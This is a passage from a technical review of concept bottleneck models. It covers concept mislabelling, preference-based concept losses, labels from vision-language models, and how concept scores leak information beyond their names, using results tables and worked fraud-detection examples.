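Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, change the concept loss itself. Their method, concept preference optimization, adapts a technique for training language models on pairs of answers, one of which people prefer. Ordinary training assumes that the label in the dataset is correct. The new loss assumes only that it is better than a label drawn at random from the model's own prediction:

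L = −E[log σ(log(π(e|x)/π₀(e|x)) − log(π(e′|x)/π₀(e′|x)))].

Here σ is the sigmoid, π(e|x) is the probability the model gives the dataset's label e for input x, e′ is the label drawn from the model, and E is the average over examples and draws. The prior π₀ is a starting guess about the labels, and it cancels out if it gives "yes" and "no" equal probability.

For a single concept, if the drawn label matches the dataset's label, the loss is constant and training changes nothing. If they differ, the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy, −log π(e|x). This happens with probability 1 − π(e|x), so the average gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by that probability. Suppose a concept is wrongly labelled "present" and the model's probability for "present" is already 0.9. The gradient raising the concept's score has size 0.1 under cross-entropy, but only 0.01 on average under the new loss. The last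 stage of memorising a wrong label is therefore much slower.

The protection is weaker when the model disagrees with the wrong label. If the wrong label is "present" and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the force toward that label is 0.9 under cross-entropy and 0.81 under the new loss. Penaloza and colleagues prove that flipped labels shift the gradient of the new loss less than they shift the gradient of cross-entropy. But halving the cross-entropy loss would also reduce the shift, so the proof alone does not explain the method's success.

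The experiments are more persuasive. In one, Penaloza and colleagues altered labels within groups of related concepts, much as an annotator might mistake red wings for brown. The table gives results for jointly trained bottleneck models on birds.

| Concept groups altered | Species accuracy, cross-entropy | Species accuracy, preference loss | Concept AUC, cross-entropy | Concept AUC, preference loss |
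|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 0.937 | 0.952 |
| 10% | 74.1% | 79.6% | 0.914 | 0.941 |
| 20% | 71.9% | 79.3% | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| 30% | 68.1% | 78.4% | 0.757 | 0.804 |
| 40% | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.652 | 0.695 |

The preference loss improves both decisions and concepts in every row, but it protects the decisions much more. Between the first row and the last, species accuracy falls by only two points while concept AUC falls from 0.952 to 0.695. The model evidently identifies birds without relying on recognising the named concepts well.

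The weaker concept gradient may be part of the reason, because in joint training it gives the decision loss more influence over the scores. Results without added errors fit this explanation. The preference loss raised species accuracy by 4.7 points in joint training but only 1.1 points in sequential training, where the decision loss cannot change the concepts. Penaloza and colleagues instead attribute the gain on clean data to errors that training itself introduces, such as when random cropping removes the bird's tail from a photograph.

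### Decisions that tolerate wrong concept scores

Another approach makes the decision less sensitive to the concept predictor's mistakes without changing the predictor. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* replaces the usual weighted sum with a prototype for each class, which lists the concepts that should be present or absent. The model adds up the differences between the concept scores and each prototype, and chooses the class with the smallest total. For example, a score of 0.7 for a concept that should be present adds 0.3. No concept can add more than 1, whereas in a weighted sum one wrong score with a large weight can decide the outcome.

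The researchers took trained models and moved up to half of the concept scores for each test image to the wrong side of 0.5. With these errors, the prototype classifier was more accurate than logistic regression on photographs of birds, skin lesions and everyday objects, particularly at moderate to high error rates. Without them, it was slightly less accurate, at 76.0% against 76.5% on birds and 64.8% against 66.3% on skin lesions. The researchers didn't change the training labels, so the test measures the effect of wrong concept predictions rather than wrong labels. If a rule had consistently mislabelled a concept, the prototypes would include the mistake.

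### From random flips to rules and models

Most of these experiments flip labels regardless of what the image shows. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) notes that errors from weak supervision often depend on the input. Park and colleagues tried more structured errors, such as flipping labels within groups of related concepts, and found similar damage overall, with slightly larger losses in concept accuracy at high error rates. But these errors still affected photographs at random, so we can infer little from them about the effect of a labeling rule that fails on the same kind of payment every time.

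Penaloza and colleagues flipped labels more often where the original annotators had been less sure, from 10% for the most confident answers to 40% for the least. The preference loss still raised species accuracy from 73.3% to 79.3% and concept AUC from 0.876 to 0.913. These flips imitate human errors on difficult images, but not the errors of a labeling rule that measures the wrong thing.

Input-dependent errors are not always worse in practice. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) compared errors that imperfect classifiers made on clear, small photographs with errors that classifiers made on degraded ones. At error rates of about 10% and 20%, networks trained on either kind were about equally accurate. However, popular methods for handling wrong labels failed on the errors from some types of degradation, although they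 worked on a similar rate of errors from the imperfect classifiers. Such methods therefore need testing on the kind of errors that a given rule or model makes.

A small experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that systematic label errors can do less damage than random ones. They asked ChatGPT which of the 112 concepts each bird species has, and its answers had an agreement score of 21.8% with the original labels. A bottleneck model trained on these answers still identified 68.5% of birds, compared with 74.3% when trained on the original labels and 57.7% when those labels were randomly flipped at a rate of 10%. ChatGPT's labels were the same for every photograph of a species, so the model could use them to tell species apart even where they were wrong. These consistent errors left much of the information needed for identification intact, while random flips mostly destroyed it. The model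 could therefore make good decisions from concepts that did not match their names.

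## Can vision-language and language models supply the labels?

The labels Park and colleagues got from ChatGPT described whole species. A vision-language model, which has learned from pictures paired with text, can label each photograph separately without experts. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used this idea to build the first concept bottleneck model for ImageNet. They report that their method takes only a few hours even for very large datasets.

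Cheap labels also make long concept lists affordable. Koh and colleagues used 112 attributes for birds. Later bird models that take their concepts from a language model use 370, 723 or at least 2,000, according to Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*

### From a class name to a bottleneck

Most of these models go through four steps:

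1. **Propose concepts.** A language model receives the name of each class and lists its typical features. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, follow the label-free method and use prompts such as "List the most important features for recognizing something as a 'goldfish'".
2. **Score or locate them.** A vision-language model compares each training image with each concept. It produces either a similarity score or a box around the place where the concept appears.
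3. **Train the concept layer.** The new network learns to predict these scores or labels from the image.
4. **Fit the decision layer.** With the concept layer frozen, a linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept scores.

The last step usually includes a penalty on the weights w of the decision layer, so that training minimises

L_decision + μ·(½(1 − β)·Σw² + β·Σ|w|),

where μ sets the strength of the penalty and β the balance between its two parts. The part with absolute values pushes many weights to exactly zero, which keeps the explanations short.

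The language model's proposed concepts need filtering, and some bad ones remain afterward. Debole and colleagues found "a Mohs hardness of 10", a property of minerals, in the label-free model's published list of bird concepts. The list also contained "loud, rasping voice", which a photograph can't show.

### Similarity and presence

The label-free method scores concepts with CLIP, a model that turns an image into a vector u and a phrase into a vector v. The score is the cosine of the angle between them,

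sim = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖),

which lies between −1 and 1. It measures how well the phrase matches the picture, and no particular value means "present". Suppose two photographs score 0.24 and 0.27 for "yellow beak". The second is the better match, but both birds might have yellow beaks, or neither. A yellow flower beside a bird with a dark beak could also raise the score.

*VLG-CBM* (2024) replaces the similarity score with an object detector that accepts any phrase. Given "yellow beak", the detector draws a box around each match and gives it a confidence score. This is much closer than a similarity score to a statement that the concept is present, and a person can check it by looking at the box. The method also uses the detector to remove concepts that aren't visual, although "a trackpad or mouse" remained on its list of concepts for birds.

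A detector's labels can still depend on the image's class as well as its content. Li and Huai, who use the same kind of detector, search each training image only for the concepts that the language model listed for that image's class. If "yellow belly" is on the list for one species but not for another, birds of the second species never get the label, even if their bellies are yellow. The concept labels therefore contain information about the class before training begins.

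### Do the labels match expert labels?

Debole and colleagues tested how this kind of supervision affects the concepts that a model learns. They gave every model the same list of concepts, taken from datasets with human labels, so that they could compare each learned concept with its true value. The three datasets were:

- **Shapes3D:** computer-drawn scenes with 42 concepts, such as "red floor" and "pill shaped object". The decision is whether the scene contains a red pill.
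- **CelebA:** photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts, such as "eyeglasses". The decision is the person's gender.
- **CUB:** the bird photographs, with 112 concepts and 200 species.

They first compared the labels themselves. CLIP gives only similarities, so they had to use true labels to fit a cut-off for each concept, even though the label-free method is meant to work without them. They also tested LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that answers questions about images. The table gives precision and recall in percent, averaged over concepts. Precision falls when a model marks absent concepts, and recall falls when it misses present ones.

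| Labelling model | Shapes: precision | Shapes: recall | Faces: precision | Faces: recall | Birds: precision | Birds: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 | 30 | 58 | 65 | 53 | 58 |
| Grounding DINO (detector) | 18 | 64 | 56 | 54 | 97 | 90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 13 | 13 | 69 | 67 | 92 | 66 |

The poor results on shapes are surprising because all three models' training data surely included colours and simple solids. Debole and colleagues suspect that computer-drawn scenes differ too much from the models' training images.

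At least for LLaVA, the good results on birds may overstate how well the model detects concepts in images. LLaVA was given the image's correct class in its prompt before being asked whether the concept was present, so it could answer partly from what it had learned about the species. Such answers would match the reference labels well if all photographs of a species share the same attributes, as they do in the data that Koh and colleagues used.

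All three labelling models were modest in size. Debole and colleagues note that larger ones might do better but are rarely used for this purpose because of their cost. Today's vision-language models are much stronger and would probably make fewer mistakes, but such a prompt would still supply information about the class.

### Good decisions from poor concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained bottleneck models on these labels and compared them with a model trained on the human labels. On the shapes, the label-free model detected red pills almost as well, with an F1 of 0.96 against 0.99, but its concepts were much worse. In the journal version, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) report that its score for "green object" also reflected green and lime floors and walls, as one would expect from a similarity score, which can respond to green anywhere in the picture. The model's concept scores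 also carried little information about the object's shape, although the task was to find a pill, so its explanations could hardly show how it distinguished a pill from a cube.

The label-free model also identified birds about as well as the model trained on human labels, with an F1 of 0.68 against 0.69. Yet its concept scores ranked photographs no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.45. (This figure comes from a 2026 follow-up described below. The original study's "AUC" values seem to be on another scale, since it gives 0.31 for a model that scores 0.72 in the follow-up.)

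Debole and colleagues also estimated leakage. They trained one simple classifier to predict the class from the true concepts and another to predict it from the model's concept scores, starting with the concepts least related to the class and adding one at a time. Leakage is the average advantage of the model's scores over the true concepts in predicting the class, scaled so that the maximum is 1. On faces it was 0.41 with human labels, 0.53 for the label-free model, 0.92 for VLG-CBM and 0.99 with LLaVA's labels. The prompt may explain the last figure, because it included the person's gender, which the bottleneck had to predict.

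On birds the order was reversed, with leakage of 0.10 for human labels and at most 0.02 for the others. But Debole and colleagues point out that this measure can miss leakage in a model that makes poor decisions. It also can't detect much leakage when the true concepts already identify the class almost perfectly, as they probably do for birds.

Decision accuracy had no consistent relationship with concept quality across the datasets. Models with more accurate decisions tended to have better concepts on shapes but worse ones on faces. Over all 75 trained models, decision F1 tended to rise with leakage (rank correlation 0.64).

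### Random strings as concepts

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain how a model can decide well with meaningless concepts. In the label-free model, one linear layer turns image features into concept scores and another turns those scores into a decision. Two linear layers in a row amount to one:

W_f(W_c·f(x)) = (W_f·W_c)·f(x) = W·f(x),

where f(x) stands for the image features and W_c and W_f are the weights of the two layers.

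Suppose a bottleneck computes two concept scores, 2a + b and a − b, from features a and b. If the decision layer computes three times the first score minus the second, the result is 5a + 4b. A bottleneck with different concepts, say a + b and b, could produce the same result with weights of 5 and −1. The decision would be identical, but the concepts used to explain it would differ.

Tapli and colleagues tested this on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. They replaced the sensible concepts with words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, or with random strings such as "hboxpfschan". Linear bottlenecks still reached over 85% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier trained directly on the image features. Even a nonsense string has a text vector, so an image's similarity to that string is another measurement of the image. With enough of these measurements, a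 linear layer can recover most of the information it needs to classify the image.

The first remedy is a non-linear concept layer. Image features pass through a linear layer, a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), and a second linear layer that gives the concept scores. The ReLU prevents the whole model from being equivalent to a single linear step. With sensible concepts, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 82.3%.

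To recover some of the lost accuracy, Tapli and colleagues trained the decision layer to imitate a linear classifier on the raw features as well as to predict the correct class. This raised accuracy to about 85.5%. With irrelevant concepts, accuracy fell by roughly 25 points, so the choice of concepts now mattered. But it was still about 60% on a task where guessing would give 1%, so much of the information evidently still gets through irrelevant concepts. They say that the imitation step needs checking for leakage.

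They also propose a score for judging a concept list before training. For each image, the program standardises the similarities, takes the 100 highest and converts them into shares p that add up to 1. It then computes the entropy,

H = −Σ p·log p.

H is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of log 100 ≈ 4.61 when all 100 match equally well. With similarities from a vision-language model called SAIL, H averaged 3.66 on ImageNet100 for sensible concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings.

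The score is less useful with other models. With CLIP, bird photographs averaged 4.46 for the expert attributes and 4.42 for Roman law, so the score ranked the legal terms as the better description of birds. On ImageNet100, CLIP's scores for the two lists were nearly equal. Tapli and colleagues accept that no single threshold works for every model, but the bird result is a more serious problem because it puts the two lists in the wrong order.

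### Adding a few expert labels

In *Concepts Worth Having*, another reply to the 2025 study, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) use experts again, but only for a few hundred images. They argue that a vision-language model can place similar images close together even when its individual labels are unreliable, so they discard its labels and keep its image vectors.

A Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating unknown values from nearby known ones, then predicts the concepts of every other image. It measures the similarity of two image vectors z and z′ by

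K = α²·exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²).

The constants α and ρ are estimated from the data. An expert-labelled image at a distance ρ has a relative similarity of exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, and one three times as far away has about 0.01. Close matches therefore dominate the prediction, much as in the neighbour method of Hu and colleagues. The Gaussian process also gives an uncertainty, which is high where no labelled image is near. The program uses this uncertainty to choose which concepts an expert should label next. Finally, a linear decision layer is trained on the predicted concepts of all the training images.

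The table compares this method with others when 340 images have expert labels, which is 0.71% of the shape images and 7% of the bird images. Each cell gives the F1 for decisions, then the AUC for concepts. LaBo feeds CLIP's similarities directly to the decision layer. DINO is an image model that learned without text, not the detector of similar name. The skin-lesion task is to tell benign lesions from malignant ones, using seven lesion types as concepts.

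| Training | Shapes | Faces | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck, all images labelled | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.68 / 0.91 | 0.69 / 0.97 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, 340 images labelled | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.65 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.84 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.98 / 0.66 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.27 / 0.66 |
| Label-free | 0.96 / 0.72 | 0.99 / 0.68 | 0.51 / 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.45 |
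| VLG-CBM | 0.49 / 0.68 | 0.98 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.50 | 0.60 / 0.91 |
| Gaussian process, CLIP vectors | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.82 | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.80 / 0.92 |
| Gaussian process, DINO vectors | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.83 | 0.69 / 0.92 | 0.88 / 0.94 |

On shapes, faces and skin lesions, an ordinary bottleneck with 340 labelled images (second row) learned better concepts than any of the three models with machine-made labels. On birds, only VLG-CBM did better than the ordinary bottleneck. Machine-made labels are therefore most convincing for common subjects such as birds, and they were close to useless for skin lesions, where expert labels are hardest to get. A company that wants to explain fraud decisions probably faces a similar problem.

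The Gaussian process improves on that row throughout, but partly because of the image vectors. With DINO vectors, a simple linear classifier trained on the same expert labels predicted concepts for faces and skin lesions as well as the Gaussian process did. The vectors probably also explain why the method identified birds much better than the fully labelled bottleneck, at 0.88 against 0.69, since the two models' concept predictions were about equally accurate.

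A clearer advantage of the Gaussian process is that its concept scores are well calibrated, so they can be read as probabilities. Its calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.04 on all four datasets, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the fully labelled bottleneck.

### A guarantee and its limits

Li and Huai try to make machine-made labels more dependable without expert labels. As in VLG-CBM, a language model proposes the concepts and a detector draws boxes around those it finds, giving each box a confidence t. The program keeps a concept if t ≥ 1 − λ. Earlier methods chose this cut-off by hand, but Li and Huai choose λ with conformal risk control, which comes with a mathematical guarantee.

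The program sets aside a fifth of the training images for calibration. It then measures three losses on the concepts kept for each image:

- **Discriminability** is low if the kept concepts resemble the image strongly in comparison with the concepts of other classes.
- **Coverage** is low if every concept proposed for the class is close in meaning to one of those kept.
- **Diversity** is low if the kept concepts differ from one another in meaning.

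For each loss, the user sets a limit α. The program looks for the smallest λ at which the average loss over the N calibration images is at most

α − (1 − α)/N,

and uses the largest of the three results. With α = 0.2 and 1,000 images, the average must be no more than 0.1992. The small margin allows for chance in the choice of calibration images. If new images come from the same source as the calibration images, the expected value of each loss on them is at most α.

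The guarantee does not cover whether the labels are true. All three losses come from the similarity of images and phrases, and none measures whether a label matches what the image shows. The losses also fall as the program keeps more concepts, so stricter limits force λ up and the program accepts boxes in which the detector has less confidence. In one of the paper's examples, the procedure correctly drops "yellow eyes" from a bird that lacks them, but the guarantee does not ensure this.

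The effect on decisions was small. The method identified 75.5% of birds, compared with 74.4% for VLG-CBM and 63.4% for LaBo. On the species that each model found hardest, accuracy was 25.0%, 20.0% and 16.7%, respectively. That gain came from an extra step that copies patches showing rare concepts into other training images. Without it, accuracy on the hardest species was 20.0%. Li and Huai did not compare their labels with expert ones, so their results do not show whether the labels became more accurate.

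### Finding the concepts before naming them

All of these methods start with a list of names and then look for matching images. *AnyBottle* reverses the order. It takes its candidate concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each patch of an image with a few active units out of thousands. The bottleneck is then trained to reproduce the outputs of a black-box classifier.

In each round, the program predicts the teacher's outputs from the concepts chosen so far and records the remaining error R. It takes the images with the largest errors and finds the patches that matter to the teacher but not yet to the bottleneck. Among the units active in those patches, it adds the one with the highest

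s = ‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖,

where c lists the unit's activations on all the images. A high s means that the unit is active where the error is large and of a consistent kind. In one run on ten categories of objects, round 11 added a unit for toothed chains, which helped with chainsaws, and round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

Over six image datasets, the bottleneck needed 145 concepts on average and was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the teacher. When the program chose concepts at random, it needed 231 and was 2.1 points less accurate. The method also works on text. It sorted news articles by topic with 94 concepts and 90.4% accuracy, the same as a linear classifier that used 31,477. (Language models can also label text with named concepts directly, as in a system called Atlas.)

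The units are named only after selection, so a wrong name cannot affect the model's decisions, but it can mislead the reader. For images, an automated agent proposes names and tests them, for example by editing a picture to see whether a unit responds to colour or shape. For the news articles, one language model described each unit and another used the description to predict how active the unit would be on new articles. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.47, so the descriptions captured only part of what the units respond to.

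AnyBottle also copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher recognises boats by the water around them, the program will select a unit for water. The explanation would then accurately describe a bad reason. A person could notice this by reading through the list of names, which is practical with a few dozen but not with thousands.

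## Do concept scores carry information beyond their names?

Suppose a model scores two payments 0.61 and 0.69 for "suspicious payment". Both payments have the concept, so an analyst who reads anything above 0.5 as "present" would be right to treat the scores alike. But the first payment is legitimate and the second is fraudulent, and the decision layer can use the second decimal to separate them. With a weight of 100 and a constant of −65, it gives the first a fraud probability of 2% and the second 98%. The score therefore carries information beyond whether the named concept is present, which is called leakage.

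Such a code lowers the joint training loss. If both payments scored 0.69, the decision layer could do no better than a probability of 50% for each, which gives an average decision loss of about 0.7. Lowering one score to 0.61 cuts that loss to about 0.02 and raises the average concept loss only from 0.37 to 0.43. Both scores stay above 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%, whereas in the earlier gradient example the decision loss pushed a score to the wrong side of 0.5. The concept's AUC is also perfect as long as every payment without the concept scores below 0.61. A heavier weight on the concept loss would narrow the gap between the two scores, but a decision layer with a larger weight on the concept score could get the same signal from 0.98 and 0.99.

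### The findings of 2021

Two papers found leakage within a year or so of the first modern bottleneck models. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee x-ray models with a single concept each. A decision layer given the concept's true value had a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models using their own predicted score for the same concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. The predicted scores must therefore contain information beyond the concept's true value.

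Independently trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, about as low as the true concept allows. Margeloiu and colleagues group sequential training with independent training, but for nine of the ten concepts, their sequential models had lower errors than the true concept allows, by up to 0.09.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed why sequential training does not prevent leakage. They classified handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always absent and their true labels gave no information about the task. They first trained the concept predictor without task labels. A second network then predicted odd or even from the two concept scores with 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The scores were useful because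 a concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between, for example, "4" and "not 4". Different digits lie at different distances, so the score partly indicates which digit the image shows.

A second experiment had three independent concepts, and the task was to say whether at least two were present. A network given the true values of only two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875, because it had to guess in half of the cases. A jointly trained bottleneck with labels for the same two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the missing third concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not fix this, because the unit did not consistently learn that concept.

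### Two ways to measure it

Measures of leakage use mutual information. I(A;B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and the entropy H(B) is the uncertainty about B to begin with. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage. In concepts-task leakage, the predicted score Ĉ carries more information about the decision Y than the true concept C does, so that I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y). Their measure for concept i is

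CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y)).

CTL runs from 0 to 1. Suppose half of all payments are fraudulent whether or not the concept is present, but the second decimal of the concept score always indicates whether a payment is fraudulent. CTL is then 1, because the true concept carries no information about fraud and the score carries all of it.

In interconcept leakage, two scores carry more information about each other than the true concepts do:

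ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Subtracting the second term matters because real concepts are often related. For example, black wings and a black back tend to occur together, and a good model's scores should reflect that.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead ask what the scores add once all the true concepts are known:

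I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c).

Leakage can be estimated by training two classifiers to predict the decision, one from the true concepts alone and the other from the true concepts and the scores together. The estimate is how much better the second classifier predicts the decision than the first.

The two measures can disagree. If the score for "suspicious items" also encodes "suspicious device", and both concepts are on the list, CTL can rise while the conditional measure stays at zero, because the true concepts already include the device. Conversely, if a score lost some information about its own concept and gained an equal amount about the customer's country, CTL would be zero but the conditional measure would detect the country. Both measures also count some harmless information as leakage. For example, if a label records only whether there is a bone spur, a score that also reflects the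 spur's size carries extra information, but that information fits the score's name.

A low leakage value does not guarantee a good explanation either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports almost no leakage for one type of concept model, but only because that model predicts the decision from the image instead of from its concepts.

Park tests for leakage more directly by retraining a model after shuffling the concept labels among the training images. Shuffled labels contain no information about the image or the decision, so any accuracy above chance points to leakage. In this test and a second one, the label-free model leaked strongly, while Park's latent class model showed no sign of leakage.

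### What raises leakage

Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy but different leakage. In one pair, both models predicted every concept and every decision correctly on computer-drawn shapes. They differed only in the concept weight λ, which was 0.1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. When the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, the first model's decision accuracy stayed at 100%, while the second's fell to about 33%. The second model's decision layer had depended on the exact values of the predicted scores, which the replacement removed.

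CTL correlated significantly with this kind of loss in all eight datasets, with correlations ranging from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84. ICL was a weaker predictor, and an older measure, the oracle impurity score, was weaker still. The oracle impurity score also gave clearly positive values for models with hard bottlenecks, which should leak little or nothing.

Parisini and colleagues identify four causes of leakage:

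- **A low concept weight.** Leakage falls as λ rises, but it levels off above zero. At values above about 10, the models sometimes failed to learn the decision, or leaked more again.
- **Scores with too much room.** Unbounded logits leaked more than probabilities, even with a high concept weight.
- **Missing concepts.** Removing a large share of the concepts raised leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. For example, a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade might also need to know whether the cancer has spread. It has an incentive to hide that information in the tumour grade.
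- **A decision layer that is too simple.** In 7 of 9 comparisons, leakage was higher when a linear layer had to learn a decision that is not a weighted sum of the concepts.

A simple decision layer can also cause concept scores to carry information beyond their names. Suppose a payment is fraudulent when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of true yes-or-no values can express this rule. But the network can give scores of 0.99 and 0.40 when one concept is present, 0.55 and 0.55 when both are, and 0.01 and 0.01 when neither is. Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and the decision layer can identify fraud by checking whether the sum exceeds 1.25. People choose a simple decision layer because they can read its weights, but it can make the scores harder to interpret.

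Belém and colleagues built a fraud model with a simple decision layer and 14 concepts, which probably leave out something relevant to fraud. They did not measure the model's leakage.

Makonnen and colleagues tested the reliability of the estimates on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information entered the scores. The estimates generally fell when the true leakage fell, and in a preliminary test with jointly trained models they fell as λ rose. But the results depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most stable. Random forests often gave negative estimates, which are impossible for a quantity of information, and hardly responded to changes in the true leakage. Small datasets and noise made every method less stable. Both approaches need true concept labels, so leakage would be difficult to measure in a fraud model with fewer than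 500 expert-labelled test payments.

### Concept embedding models

A concept embedding model gives each concept more room on purpose. For every input, it computes a vector v⁺ for "present", a vector v⁻ for "absent" and an ordinary concept score c. It then passes the mixture

c·v⁺ + (1 − c)·v⁻

to the decision layer. Training compares only c with the concept label, so the vectors can carry anything about the input that helps with the decision. A person who corrects the concept sets c to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors but leaves its contents alone.

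These models are often as accurate as networks without concepts, and Parisini and colleagues attribute this mainly to leakage. Models whose vectors carried more information about the decision made it more accurately, but decision accuracy had no clear relationship with concept accuracy. They also cite an earlier finding that removing up to 90% of the concepts from training barely changed accuracy at identifying bird species. This fits Hu and colleagues' earlier comparison, in which an embedding model identified far more birds than a plain bottleneck with similar concept accuracy.

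A higher concept weight reduces leakage in ordinary bottlenecks, but in embedding models it made each vector more informative about the other concepts as well as its own. Parisini and colleagues also found that on two of five datasets, the vector matching the true concept value carried more information about the decision than the concept's other vector. Training these models includes random corrections, so they can learn to put useful information in the vector that a correct intervention will select. A rise in accuracy when people correct the concepts is therefore weak evidence that an embedding model uses them as named.

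### Encoding a concept and nothing else

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the problem lies in the training objective. The concept loss rewards a variable for containing enough information to predict its concept but does not penalise it for containing anything else. One real number can hold a great deal of information, so a narrow layer is not necessarily a bottleneck. In the extreme, a single variable could encode the whole input and still have a perfect concept loss.

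To test whether concept scores carry information beyond their names, researchers withheld some properties of the images from the concept list and measured how much the concept layer revealed about them beyond what the listed concepts already did. In drawn scenes, the concept layer removed 18% of the uncertainty about withheld properties that affected the decision and 21% of the uncertainty about the camera's orientation, which was irrelevant to the decision. The decision loss therefore explains only part of this extra information, because networks also retain information that training gives them no reason to discard.

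Their remedy adds a third term to the loss. For a yes-or-no concept, it pulls the variable z towards a fixed target t, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent:

L = L_decision + β·L_concept + γ·Σ(z − t)².

(The last term is shown without its constant factor.) Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each variable. The scores 0.61 and 0.69 correspond to logits of 0.45 and 0.80. This noise would obscure the difference between them, and the penalty would pull both logits towards 3.

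The table shows results without the penalty, with a low γ, and with a high γ. "Leakage" is the percentage reduction in uncertainty about withheld properties relevant to the decision. Accuracy is also in percent.

| Images | Leakage: none | Leakage: low γ | Leakage: high γ | Accuracy: none | Accuracy: low γ | Accuracy: high γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (MPI3D) | 28.1 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 92.7 | 24.9 |
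| Drawn scenes (Shapes3D) | 18.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Animals | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 88.7 |

On the first two datasets, the high penalty removed all measurable leakage and most of the accuracy. Models that pass only yes or no to the decision layer reached 24% and 30% accuracy on these datasets, which is roughly what the listed concepts can support. Nearly all the accuracy above that level had come from leakage. On the drawn scenes, only 2.5% leakage remained with a low penalty, yet every decision was still correct, so a little leakage can be enough for full accuracy.

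The penalty reduced leakage much less on photographs. Leakage hardly changed on CIFAR-10, and the drop on bird images was not much larger than the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely is difficult on varied images.

Galliamov and colleagues penalise the information that the concept layer carries about the input as a whole, I(X;C). With this penalty, accuracy mostly held steady or rose. The accuracy of a joint soft bottleneck rose from 70.8% to 72.7% on birds, and from 79.7% to 86.0% on aPY, a varied set of photographs of objects and animals. The bottleneck's oracle impurity score on birds fell from 4.7 to 2.0.

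Reduced leakage probably did not cause these gains. Parisini and colleagues found the impurity score unreliable, and in this study it was higher for an independently trained hard bottleneck (3.8) than for the penalised soft one. The penalty also does not distinguish leaked information from information about the named concept, since both are information about the input. Galliamov and colleagues tracked information during training and found that ordinary bottlenecks compressed the input more than the penalised ones did. The method may be a useful regulariser that improves accuracy for other reasons.

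### Hard bottlenecks and separate training

A hard bottleneck removes the code in the opening example by rounding both 0.61 and 0.69 to 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts were unrelated to the decision. Models with soft scores were still highly accurate, but with hard scores accuracy dropped to about 50%, as it should when the concepts are irrelevant.

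Rounded scores can still carry information beyond their concepts' names. A jointly trained hard model can output the wrong value for a concept when that value helps predict the decision, although this lowers its concept accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about an image. This is a different problem, because the concepts together identify the image even if the scores reveal nothing beyond the concepts they stand for. Long lists of random phrases support good decisions for a similar reason.

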